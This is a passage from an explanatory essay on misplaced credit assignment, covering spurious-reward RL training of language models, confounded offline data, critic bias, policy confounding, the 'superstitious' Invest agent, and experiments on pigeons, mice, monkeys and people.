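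In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for this recall inside the model. They copied internal signals from a trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer, and traced the recovery of memorised answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the effect by scaling particular neurons, and they found no comparable pattern in Llama. This is good evidence that such training can bring out memorised answers, but it is less direct evidence about random rewards because some of the key measurements came from models rewarded for wrong answers.

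Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation either. Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems and still found large gains in some versions of OLMo-2. They also trained two versions of the model on the same stored answers and random rewards. The later version gained more on average, so the result depended on what the model had learned before the random rewards began, not just on the quality of the answers.

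*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in language-model training, calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It finds agreement that a strong existing habit can keep a learner from behaving as the standard analysis of the reward predicts.

The most telling result for a single learner may be how much the runs differed. Mao and colleagues started eight runs from one OLMo-2 version that had 13.5% accuracy. The average gain was 26.8 points, but most of it came from four runs that reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. In another set of 16 runs, the average gain was only 4.5 points, while the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

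## When does more experience fail to correct the mistake?

An agent that drifts by luck is as likely to become restrained as aggressive. Other mistakes push every agent in the same direction, and more games only make the wrong estimate more precise. This can happen when an agent learns from records of other players, when its model treats different situations as the same, or when its settled habits keep it away from the cases that would expose the mistake.

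### Learning from other players' records

Suppose a learner studies a large archive of games in which half the players are strong. Strong players threaten in 80% of their games and win 90%, while weak players threaten in 20% and win 30%. Threats don't affect either group's chance of winning, and the archive doesn't show which players were strong.

Strong players made four out of five of the threats, so the win rate after a threat is

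0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

Weak players account for four out of five games without threats, which gives

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

A learner that takes these figures at face value concludes that threats raise the win rate by 36 percentage points. Now suppose an agent plays the games itself, and is strong in half of them and weak in the other half, but can't tell which. If it chooses at random when to threaten, it is strong equally often in games with and without threats, and it wins 60% of both.

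*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes how selecting records by the action players took also changes the distribution of the hidden factor. Here, strong players make up 80% of the records with threats and 20% of those without, but an agent that can't see its own strength has a 50% chance of being strong whether or not it threatens.

A bigger archive makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The measured gap typically varies by about 9 points with 100 games and about 0.9 with 10,000, but in both cases it centres on 36 instead of zero. Adding records from better players may not correct it either. According to *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), standard methods for learning from other policies' data can miss the best policy when important factors are hidden, and adding good-quality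 records doesn't fix this.

The learner also cannot use the archive to rule out hidden factors. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes the assumption that there are none as unverifiable from such data. As in Zhang's coin-toss example, an archive in which threats really did raise everyone's win rate from 42% to 78% could look identical to this one.

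Playing real games can correct the mistake, but only if the agent sometimes chooses restraint. Suppose it starts with the archive's values, 0.78 for threats and 0.42 for restraint, and always picks the action with the higher value. As it plays, its estimate for threats falls to about 0.60, which is still above 0.42, so it keeps threatening. If it explores in 10% of games, like the earlier TD learner, its estimate for restraint comes within 0.02 of the true value, 0.60, after about 420 games.

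### Asking for a win

Return-conditioned learning instead uses such archives to train a network to predict which action a recorded player took, given the situation and the return that followed. To make the agent play well, the user enters a high return, and the agent takes the action the network predicts. The Decision Transformer is a well-known example.

In the archive of strong and weak players, the recorded players threatened 50% of the time, but 65% of the wins included a threat, so an agent asked for a win would threaten 65% of the time. In the ordinary threat game, wins are equally common with and without threats, so the agent would threaten as often as the recorded players did.

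The method has a further weakness when luck affects the result, even if the records have no hidden factor. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate it with a gambling game that has three actions, each taken in a third of the records. One action always pays 1. One of the two gambles pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the recorded games that paid exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies that mixture, and on average it gets

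2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data can't correct the mistake when the learner compares only games with the same return, because the games in which a gamble lost have a different return and are left out. A risky attack that occasionally wins would look better than it is for the same reason.

Paster and colleagues also tested this in two larger games. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the return-conditioned agent's best success rate was 57%, and using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve it. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to guard the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the records came from a player who always dropped pieces there. The agent's best average result, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.2 according to the paper's text but 0.8 according to its results table.

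Their remedy, called ESPER, sorts the recorded games into groups so that knowing a game's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond. It then replaces each game's return with its group's average, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one. ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling game, 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in 2048. Conservative Q-learning, a method based on action values, also scored 1.0 in the gambling game, so learning from records doesn't have to confuse luck with skill. But averaging wouldn't correct the mistake in the archive of strong and weak players, because the average over all games with threats is still 78%.

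*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that return-conditioned learning finds the best policy only if the environment has almost no randomness, the records cover expert play, and each return points to a single best action. The threat game does not meet the first and third conditions.

### One estimate for different opponents

An agent that learns only from its own games can still credit the wrong threats. Suppose half its opponents are timid and half are stubborn, and threats raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80% against timid opponents but have no effect on stubborn ones. An agent that can't tell the two types apart learns only the average win rates, which are 65% after threats and 50% after restraint. It then credits every threat with 15 percentage points, which is 15 too few against timid opponents and 15 too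 many against stubborn ones.

This average is correct, so more games won't change it. Always threatening is also the best policy available to an agent that can't tell the opponents apart. Even if threats lowered the win rate against stubborn opponents by 10 points, they would still raise the average win rate by 10 points, and the agent would learn to threaten everyone.

An agent that can tell the opponents apart may still make the mistake if its policy shares some parameters between them. Suppose the log-odds of threatening are θ₀ + θ₁ against timid opponents and θ₀ + θ₂ against stubborn ones, and all three parameters start at zero. Games against timid opponents raise θ₀ and θ₁ equally on average. Games against stubborn opponents don't change the parameters on average, because threats make no difference in those games. The log-odds of threatening therefore rise half as fast against stubborn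 opponents as against timid ones. By the time the agent threatens 99% of timid opponents, it also threatens about 91% of stubborn ones.

More experience doesn't lower that 91%, because the extra threats don't reduce the win rate. If they did, θ₂ would fall and the agent would learn not to threaten stubborn opponents. So even with an entirely accurate policy gradient, the agent can learn a threat that works on some opponents and also use it on those it doesn't work on.

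Language models that use tools are a current example of overly broad credit. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found that models retried failed tool calls more often in runs that ended with a wrong answer. In those runs, training gives every retry, even one that worked, the same negative credit as the original failed call. As with equal credit in general, this adds noise but no average bias to the choice itself, though shared parameters can spread the penalty to tool calls elsewhere.

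### A critic that sees too little

The critic can also cause false credit. One-step TD learning scores an action using the critic's estimate of the next situation, so the score can be wrong if that estimate leaves out information.

In the earlier mix of opponents, weak ones always lose and strong ones lose 80% of the time. When the agent holds back, weak opponents retreat after the first move and strong ones stand firm. When it threatens, all of them retreat, but the strong ones return and still lose 80% of the time. The agent wins 90% of games whether or not it threatens. The critic's only input is whether the opponent retreated.

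If the agent threatens in half of its games, it wins 93.3% of the games in which the opponent retreats and 80% of the others. The critic learns both averages correctly. A threat always leads to a retreat, so it scores 0.933. Restraint leads to a retreat half the time and scores

0.5 × 0.933 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.867

Threats get 6.7 points of false credit because they make the opponent retreat, which is usually a sign of a weak opponent. As the agent threatens more often, the critic's value for a retreat falls, but the false credit never drops below 5 points. An agent that follows this critic will therefore keep moving towards constant threats.

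The plain Monte Carlo policy gradient, which learns from the actual result at the end of the game, doesn't have this problem. The agent wins 90% of games after a threat and 90% after restraint, so the average update is zero. Hidden factors still affect each result, but they only add noise to the updates. Using a critic purely as a baseline doesn't introduce the problem either.

Intermediate methods mix the critic's estimate with the real result. In this two-step example, giving the real result a weight of λ = 0.9 cuts the false credit from 6.7 points to about 0.7. *Muesli* (2021) notes that Monte Carlo or multi-step returns are often preferable to one-step targets when the agent can't fully observe its situation.

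Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculated this kind of bias exactly for a simple control problem. The agent tries to keep one number near zero while a second number, which it can't see, changes the first. The best policy that uses only the current observation performs 10.4% worse than an ideal controller. One-step actor-critic learning, following its average update, settles on a policy that performs 35% worse than that best available policy.

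The critic in this problem could represent the true values. But it had no way to attribute lasting changes to the hidden number, so its estimate of how sharply costs rose away from zero was about 15 times too high. Gözel started six runs at the best available policy, and all six moved away from it.

Looking further ahead fixed the problem only when λ was very close to 1. The extra cost barely changed up to λ = 0.95 and nearly disappeared between 0.98 and 0.99. The right λ depends on how long the hidden influence lasts, so these figures don't apply directly to other tasks. Neural networks showed a similar pattern after 10 million steps, with a median cost of 0.318 at λ = 0.9 and 0.234 at λ = 0.99. Giving them the last 32 observations made little difference at either setting.

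That last result is surprising, because a complete history should in principle remove the bias. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) states that one-step targets are valid under partial observation only if the critic uses the whole observation history. In the retreat example, the critic's input would only need to include whether the agent had threatened. A retreat would then be worth 0.9 after a threat and 1 after restraint, and both first moves would score 0.9. Gözel's experiment suggests that a network may receive a history without making good use of it.

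In a simulator, the critic can also use information that the agent won't have when it plays. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* that a linear critic with access to the true state avoids the error terms that arise when different states look the same to the agent. Baisero (2021) warns in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that a critic that sees the state but not the agent's history can introduce its own bias, and proposes a version that avoids it.

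### Habits that hide the evidence

An agent's own policy can also create a misleading pattern. Suppose the agent sees at the start whether an opponent is timid or tough, then moves to the left against timid opponents and to the right against tough ones. Whenever it is on the left, it attacks and wins. Its position is then enough to predict the opponent's type, so the network may stop using what the agent saw at the start. If a tough opponent later drives the agent to the left, it attacks anyway and loses.

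Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation that the network uses. The policy π confounds it if, for some situation and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in the predictions of what comes next. The left side is the reward when the agent gets there by following its policy. The "do" on the right means setting those features directly and considering every state that shares them, including states the policy never visits. In the arena, attacking on the left wins 100% of the time under the policy. If half the opponents on the left were tough and beat the attack, it would win only 50%.

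More experience doesn't help here because the new games come from the same policy. As long as the agent never meets a tough opponent on the left, every game confirms that attacking there works.

Suau and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small maze. A green or purple signal at the start indicated which of two goals would give a reward of +1, while the other gave −1. The agent could remember the signal, but it soon learned to take one path after green and another after purple, so its location was enough to identify the right goal. The researchers then tested it in a maze where a patch of ice made it slide from one path to the other.

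Agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, at first improved in both mazes, but their results in the icy maze got worse once they had settled on their paths. To see why, the researchers switched the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps, the switch changed them a lot near the goal, but by 100,000 steps it no longer had any effect there.

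The remedies they tried all made the training data more varied:

- DQN, a TD method that trains on stored experience, did well in both mazes when it kept the last 100,000 steps. With only 10,000, it developed the same bad habit.
- Even with the small store, DQN did well if it kept choosing random actions 10% of the time.
- Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze. Random actions weren't enough in another task, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

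*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up, found that training on advantages instead of raw action values also helps. When a policy has become predictable, its usual moves have advantages close to zero, while rare mistakes have large negative ones. In the key task, moving towards the door with the key always has an action value of 1, but its advantage falls from 0.305 under a random policy to 0.006 under one that picks the best action 90% of the time. Without the key, the advantage of the same move falls from −0.695 to −0.994, so the few failures count for much more than the many routine successes.

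PPO's earlier failures are puzzling because it normally uses advantages already. Suau traced them to a common extra step that rescales the advantages in each batch, and agents did badly in the key task when he put that step back. Larger batches helped in two of the three tasks but made little difference in the maze. The researchers designed these toy problems to expose the effect, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones.

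### The run to the corner

The best-known example of a pointless habit in a deep reinforcement learner comes from Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*. They trained agents on Invest, a small video game in which the player collects a few coins and can hand them to three bankers. Each banker takes the points, disappears and returns with a larger payout. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red one 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one 5 into 10 after 90. The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible.

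The researchers used A2C, a standard actor-critic method, to train five agents from different random starting points for five million frames each. Early in training, the agents bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate penalty, so they stopped bumping into the blue banker, then the red, then the green. Later they rediscovered the green one.

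All five agents ended up with the same odd routine. The agent collected the coins, invested with the green banker, ran to the far right of the map and waited in a corner. Some agents used the top corner and others the bottom. When the banker reappeared, the agent ran back, invested again and returned to its corner. The run had no effect on the payout, and waiting beside the banker would have let the agent reinvest sooner.

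The table compares A2C's average score with those of six planning programs, which could simulate the game's rules but had only 40 milliseconds per move.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Return42 | 190.12 |
| A2C | 69.6 |
| aStar | 17.53 |
| YBCriber | 10.91 |
| NovelTS | 4.8 |
| sampleMCTS | 3.5 |
| greedySearch | 1.0 |

A2C therefore beat five of the six planners despite its routine, but Return42 scored nearly three times as much. Some of the shortfall may come from discounting rather than misplaced credit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common default, the blue banker's 10 points are worth only about 4 when the agent invests, less than the 5 it gives up.

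Bontrager and colleagues give two explanations for the run. The first is superstition, which they compare with that of Skinner's pigeons. An agent happened to wander off after investing, was in a certain spot when the reward arrived, and kept going back there. The second is that the agent may have used the run as a timer, since reaching the corner took roughly as long as the banker's delay. The agent could then tell from its position how soon the payout would come.

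The choice of corners fits the timer explanation better. All five agents went to the far side of the map, though some went to the top and others to the bottom. If they had simply returned to wherever they were first rewarded, their distances might have varied more. As a timer, the run could also help agents learn. While an agent stands still, the screen looks much the same 5 steps after investing as it does after 25. Walking makes those moments look different, which could help the critic link the later reward to the investment.

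*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) gives clearer evidence that agents can use movement in this way. The agents had to measure the time between two flashes on a screen, then wait equally long before looking at a target. Agents with a built-in memory held their gaze nearly still during the first interval. Agents without one moved their gaze along a fixed path and used their position on it to track the time. These agents could do the task, but they learned it more slowly and were less accurate.

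However, those agents had to act at the right moment to earn a reward. In Invest the payout arrives without such timing, and the banker's return is visible on the screen. A timer could help the critic predict the reward, but the agent doesn't need one to collect it. A good test would be to put a countdown on the screen during training. If the run serves as a timer, agents with a countdown shouldn't need it, but a superstition could still develop. Bontrager and colleagues didn't report such a test, and their case for either explanation rests mostly on recordings of play.

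On the current evidence, "superstition" fairly describes how little the run does for the payout, but the timer better explains where the agents go. Unlike a useless threat in the threat game, the run also reduces the agent's earnings. If the walk back takes about as long as the walk out, the agent invests roughly once every 60 steps instead of every 30 and earns about half as much from the green banker.

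## Do animals and people credit actions that merely came before a reward?

Animals and people do credit actions that merely came before a reward. The best evidence comes from recent experiments in which mice and people made this mistake to a small degree but learned mostly from the actions that caused the reward. The pigeon experiment that gave superstitious conditioning its name is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests.

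### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described hungry pigeons that spent a few minutes a day in a cage with a food hopper. A clock swung the hopper within reach for 5 seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds, so, as in the threat game, nothing the bird did changed its chance of a reward.

Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking movements towards the floor without touching it. None of the birds had done these things noticeably before the regular meals began.

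Skinner's explanation was that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. If the next meal comes soon enough, the bird is probably doing the same thing again, which strengthens the habit further. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. The loop works much like the linear reward-inaction rule. On this view, the food only has to follow the act closely, a relation psychologists call contiguity, and needn't depend on it.

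Unlike that rule, Skinner's account also lets unrewarded acts weaken a habit. The birds typically repeated their movement five or six times in 15 seconds, and only the last repetition came right before food. One meal therefore had to add more strength than four or five unrewarded repetitions took away. Skinner expected short intervals to work best partly because they leave time for fewer unrewarded repetitions. Pigeons also behave in much the same way 2 seconds after a meal but vary widely after 10, so a quick second meal is more likely to follow the same act. Intervals of 15 seconds worked well and intervals of a minute much less so, although one bird with an established habit kept it up when meals came only every two minutes.

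One bird's habit began as a sharp turn of the head and grew over many hours into a hop from one foot to the other. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly quit. Free food soon brought the hop back. Skinner then extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the food, but now the bird began walking around the cage and never hopped again. This is what one would expect if accidental pairings with food select habits, since new pairings can select a different habit.

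Skinner's report is only a few pages long and omits much of what a reader would need to check it. The encyclopedia entry *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* (Steele, 2019) lists some of the gaps, including the number of sessions, how Skinner identified the responses and how close each one came to food. Skinner said that two observers could agree perfectly on counts of the six clear habits, but the only measurements in the paper are a record of one bird's steps. His explanation depends on what each bird was doing when food arrived, and the paper gives no record of that.

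### What the birds did just before food

*The "Superstition" Experiment* (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971) provides that record for six pigeons. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour, which showed how often each kind occurred in each second after a meal. Four birds got free food on two schedules, one with a meal every 12 seconds and one with meals at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds. They spent 26 to 111 daily sessions on each schedule, with 64 meals per session. Two of these birds then moved to a third schedule, on which they had to peck a key to get food once 12 seconds had passed. The remaining two of the six pigeons had only this third schedule.

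Each bird's behaviour settled into two parts. What the researchers called interim activities came soon after a meal and varied from bird to bird. They included turning in circles, flapping the wings and pecking the floor. The terminal response came later, beginning 6 to 8 seconds after food on the 12-second schedules and usually continuing until the next meal.

With free food every 12 seconds, all four birds developed the same terminal response, pecking at the wall around the food opening. If the response had been a matter of accident, the birds should have differed. If each bird had settled by luck on one of five equally likely acts, the chance of all four settling on the same one would be 1 in 125.

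Bird 49 is the clearest evidence that coming just before a reward isn't enough for an action to be credited. According to Steele, the bird spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the food opening during its first seven sessions, so about 400 meals arrived just after the same act. It then abruptly switched to pecking the wall, which it had rarely done so close to food, and pecking remained its main response in those two seconds for the next 29 sessions. If the bird had credited whatever came just before food, it should have kept its head in the opening.

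The interim activities are also a problem for Skinner's account, because they appeared reliably in every bird even though food almost never followed them directly. The overall pattern of behavior changed little when the birds had to peck to get food, so what they did between meals depended little on whether their actions earned it.

Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that the situation and the animal's evolutionary history first produce a set of likely behaviours, and that reward then eliminates some of them, much as natural selection works on variation. They pointed to other experiments in which animals kept up feeding behaviour even when it lost them the reward. Pigeons start to peck a key that lights up shortly before food, and they keep pecking it even when each peck turns off the light and cancels the meal. Accidental reward can't explain this pecking, because it prevents the reward.

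Timberlake and Lucas later ran nine experiments of this kind. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reports that nearly all of their pigeons circled away from the hopper after eating and came back partway through the interval. The birds then stepped, bobbed their heads or pressed their breasts against the wall, whereas Staddon and Simmelhag's birds had pecked. The final behavior therefore differed between the two laboratories, but within each one the pigeons behaved alike. In one test the researchers withheld food whenever a bird was near the hopper in the last three seconds, and the birds still tended to behave much the same way. Chickens on similar schedules scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when looking for food.

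### Is any of it accidental reward?

Ingvarsson and Fernandez reviewed the evidence from pigeons, rats and people and found little support for accidental reinforcement. In several experiments, researchers trained pigeons to peck a key for food and then gave them food at the same intervals whether or not they pecked. The birds were pecking just before many of the early deliveries, so by Skinner's account they should have kept pecking. Instead, their pecking usually declined, often to almost nothing. Among 20 students who had three levers to pull while rewards came on a timer, only three developed consistent superstitious habits.

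Clinical practice tests this on a larger scale. To reduce self-injury and other harmful behaviour, therapists sometimes give a client attention, food or breaks on a timer, regardless of what the client is doing. If reward readily strengthened whatever came before it, this treatment would often increase the harmful behaviour. Ingvarsson and Fernandez found that the treatment usually works and that reports of accidental strengthening are rare.

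The pigeon data did not change Skinner's mind. In a later essay quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he called accidental reinforcement "some of the best evidence of the power of operant conditioning" and suggested that this might be why Staddon and Simmelhag had challenged it.

López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025) give a more substantial reply in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*. They study schedule-induced behaviour, meaning things animals do between rewards without being required to. The standard example is a hungry rat that drinks far more water than usual when food arrives in small, spaced portions. They argue that food both provokes and reinforces such behaviour, with an effect that fades as the delay to the next portion grows.

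Their best evidence is an experiment in which rats got a pellet every 90 seconds but could shorten the wait to 30 seconds by licking a water spout at least 30 times. A second group received pellets at the same times as the first, regardless of how much they licked. The rats that could shorten the wait licked four times as much as the second group, even though both groups drank early in the wait for the next pellet.

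So reward can strengthen a schedule-induced act, even after a delay. But the first group's licks did bring food sooner. The second group is a better test of accidental credit, because its pellets came at the same times whether or not it licked. That group licked only a quarter as much as the first.

López-Tolsa and Pellón also suspect that drinking first develops shortly before food arrives, when the food can reinforce it, and that other behaviour later shifts it earlier in the interval. In an unpublished experiment with food every 30 seconds, one group of rats at first waited about 22 seconds after a pellet before drinking, and later only about 10. This fits their idea, but each group had only five rats and the differences between the groups weren't significant.

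It seems likely that the schedule and the species produce the behaviour, and that reward then adjusts how much of it occurs and when. Skinner made the stronger claim that almost any act could become a habit by accident.

### Attacks that no reward has credited

Food schedules can also provoke aggression. Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake reported in 1966 that pigeons attacked a nearby pigeon when their pecking stopped bringing food. Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta (2019), in *Avian Emotions*, note that pigeons readily peck at another pigeon, a stuffed one or their own reflection during periods without reward. The review *Frustrative nonreward* (2026) describes similar aggression in several species when a reward that had followed every response becomes intermittent, is delayed or stops.

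The timing of these attacks is hard to explain by credit. They break out when the food stops, which is when attacks built up by reward should weaken. When meals come at regular intervals, an attack soon after one meal also comes long before the next, so it should get little credit. Suppose meals come every 60 seconds, a bird attacks 10 seconds after eating, and an eligibility trace is multiplied by 0.891 each second. The attack would then get only 0.3% of the credit that an action at the moment of the next meal would get, compared with 89% for a peck one second before that meal.

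The gaps between meals may provoke a pigeon's attacks, so frequent meals and frequent attacks together don't show that food rewards attacking. Reward may still play some part, since on a repeating schedule a meal eventually follows each attack. López-Tolsa and Pellón include pigeon attack in their list of schedule-induced behaviours, which they think food can reinforce. One could test this by repeating the licking experiment with attacks, giving some birds food sooner when they attack and giving others the same meals whether or not they attack.

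When an expected reward fails to arrive, the omission can provoke a pigeon to become more aggressive at a moment when learning should be weakening its recent habits. A TD learner has no comparable reaction and only lowers its estimates for what came before.

### Dopamine after a single movement

In the pigeon experiments, researchers couldn't control which act came just before the reward. Tang, Paixao and colleagues solved this problem in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (2023) by having a computer reward mice for one particular movement. The reward was a burst of dopamine, a chemical messenger that the brain releases after an unexpected reward. Dopamine strengthens the behaviour that led up to the reward.

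Each mouse carried a small motion sensor on its head. Software divided its movements into 0.3-second pieces and sorted them into about 35 types. Whenever the mouse made the chosen movement, a laser switched on dopamine-producing neurons, which the researchers had made sensitive to light in fifteen mice. Ten control mice had the same equipment and laser, but their neurons did not respond to light.

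After 10 to 15 stimulations, the 15 mice were making the target movement significantly more often. They also made more movements that resembled it and fewer that were very different. The similar movements became more common even though the software triggered stimulation after a movement other than the target only about once in 98,000 times.

Sequences of movement that usually came within about 1.2 seconds before the target became more common early in training, while those that usually came just after the stimulation did not. The mice were therefore crediting movements that had merely happened shortly before the dopamine.

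The effect narrowed over three daily sessions. The target movement came to dominate, while many of the moderately similar movements that had increased at first became less common again. The researchers then chose a very different movement as the new target. The mice learned it in the same way, first broadly and then more narrowly, and the old target fell back to its original frequency.

To test whether the movement had to come before the dopamine, the researchers next delivered stimulation at random for an hour, at the same average rate as before. The mice stopped favouring the second target, then favoured it again when stimulation once more depended on it. The random hour was in effect Skinner's experiment with dopamine in place of grain. The mice were still making the movement at first, so stimulation must sometimes have followed it by chance, but these accidental pairings were not enough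 to maintain the habit.

Another group of mice had to make two movements in order, with any amount of time and other activity in between. Fourteen of the 15 reached the researchers' standard. Mice whose two movements were naturally far apart learned more slowly. They first homed in on the second movement, which was closest to the dopamine, and often improved suddenly once the typical gap fell below 2 to 4 seconds. They homed in on the first movement only after that.

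Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries something like the TD error, which shrinks as an ordinary reward becomes predictable. But the laser triggered the same burst of dopamine however well the mouse could predict it. That is closer to learning without a baseline, where every win counts in full, so the experiment may exaggerate how strongly a familiar reward would affect a mouse.

### People who knew better

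A further complication with people is that they may repeat a useless act after inventing a reason for it. Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016) avoided this in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* by telling participants exactly how the rewards worked.

Three kinds of shape crossed a screen one at a time, each taking 1.5 seconds. Participants could choose a shape by pressing a button, at a small cost, or let it pass. Any reward for a choice arrived 3 seconds later, often after the participant had chosen something else. Free rewards in a different colour also appeared at random, and the researchers told participants to ignore them.

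Rewards that came about 3 seconds after a choice made the participants much more likely to choose that shape again, so they clearly used what they knew about the delay. But rewards that came within 1.5 seconds of a choice also made them more likely to repeat it, although they knew that the choice couldn't have earned the reward. Rewards that came 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after a choice had no effect.

The correct credit was much stronger than the incorrect credit. In the analysis of 30 people, its t statistic was 14.6, compared with 3.0 and 4.4 for the two earliest time windows. The t statistic measures how clearly an average effect stands out from the differences between individuals. Still, knowing the causal rule didn't entirely prevent people from crediting a choice that happened to come just before a reward.

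Jocham and colleagues found two other kinds of misplaced credit. When someone had often chosen shape A in the last 30 trials, a reward for choosing shape B or C also made them more likely to choose A, as if part of the credit went to their usual behaviour. When free rewards were frequent, people pressed the button more often in general, despite the cost.

Mice also tend to repeat actions that merely came before a reward. In *Structured Credit Assignment in Mice* (2023), Miller, Freeman and colleagues trained 12 mice to turn a wheel left or right for cherry- and grape-flavoured drinks. For each mouse, the chance of getting one flavour depended on which way it turned the wheel, while the chance of getting the other was the same either way. The mice learned more from the flavour they could control, but they were also more likely to repeat a turn after getting the flavour they couldn't control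 than after getting nothing.

These results look inconsistent with the review by Ingvarsson and Fernandez, which found little sign of accidental reinforcement. I think this is mostly because the researchers measured different things.

The review looked for lasting habits, while Miller and Jocham measured how one reward affected the next few choices. If a drink is equally likely after left and right turns, it strengthens both, so the effects can largely cancel. In the threat game, the effects of wins after threats and wins after restraint likewise cancel on average. An animal can therefore repeatedly credit actions that didn't cause a reward without developing a superstition.

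### When the brain loses track of causes

Monkeys can lose much of their ability to credit the right choice and still learn something from reward. Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, studied macaques that chose among three options whose payoffs changed over time. Some had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. When the best option changed, these monkeys had trouble finding the new one.

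They switched between the options more than before, so they weren't stuck in their old habits. Their choices now followed a rough record of what they had chosen recently, rather than which choice had brought which reward. The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* (2022) places the critical area towards the outer edge of this region. When researchers damaged that area or disrupted it with ultrasound, monkeys tended to repeat any choice they had made while rewards were plentiful, whether or not that choice had caused the rewards.

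A strong player in the threat game could make much the same mistake if it tracked only how well things were going.

Brain scans of healthy people also point to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex. In the experiment by Jocham and colleagues, people whose lateral orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to earned rewards gave less credit to the choice just before a reward (a correlation of −0.46) and to their usual choice (−0.58). These figures are rough because only 23 people were scanned, and a correlation can't show that the region prevents the mistake. The damage in monkeys is better evidence of that. *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning* (Chau, Sallet and colleagues, 2015) reports scans of healthy macaques in which activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether the animals stayed with a rewarded option and left an unrewarded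 one. Signals about irrelevant rewards appeared in the amygdala, a deeper structure.

In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025) examined how people credit an earlier choice for a result when they have made another choice in between. Twenty participants chose between two shapes, each of which led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. In some blocks they saw the result of their latest choice, and in others they had to make another choice before seeing the result of the previous one.

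Participants credited the right choice both when its result followed directly and when another decision came in between, though less precisely in the second case. When the result followed directly, the researchers could identify the responsible choice from activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. With a decision in between, they couldn't reliably do this across all trials. But a region at the front of the brain carried information about the earlier choice until its result arrived. The clearer that information was, the more clearly the choice showed up in the other two regions when the result came. This suggests that people can keep a particular choice in mind until they know its outcome.

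### Where animals and algorithms differ

Both animals and algorithms tend to credit recent actions. Tang and colleagues link their results to cellular studies in which dopamine acts on a short-lived trace left by recent activity between neurons. This trace would be a biological version of an eligibility trace.

But a fading trace alone can't explain what Jocham's participants did. It always gives more credit to a choice made half a second before a reward than to one made 3 seconds before, and the participants did the opposite. They seem to have combined a weak trace with a much stronger rule about which choice mattered. An ordinary TD or policy-gradient learner starts without such a rule, so it can learn which choices lead to reward only by averaging over many rewards.

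False beliefs about what caused a reward can also misdirect learning. In a second experiment, Jocham and colleagues told people in some blocks that each reward came from their current choice, in others that it came from a choice one or two trials earlier, and in others that the delay varied. The delay actually varied in every block, but people credited whichever choice the instructions indicated. A policy-gradient learner that gave the whole final reward to every action would learn more slowly but wouldn't have this problem.

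Credit also spreads between similar actions. Tang and colleagues suggest that similar movements use overlapping groups of neurons, so dopamine that strengthens one movement also strengthens the others. Shared parameters have the same effect in a policy, as in the earlier example of the timid and stubborn opponents.

The mice later corrected much of this error, but they had a reason to, since each movement that merely resembled the target took up time in which they could have earned another burst of dopamine. A useless threat in the threat game carries no penalty, so further experience gives the agent no comparable reason to drop it.

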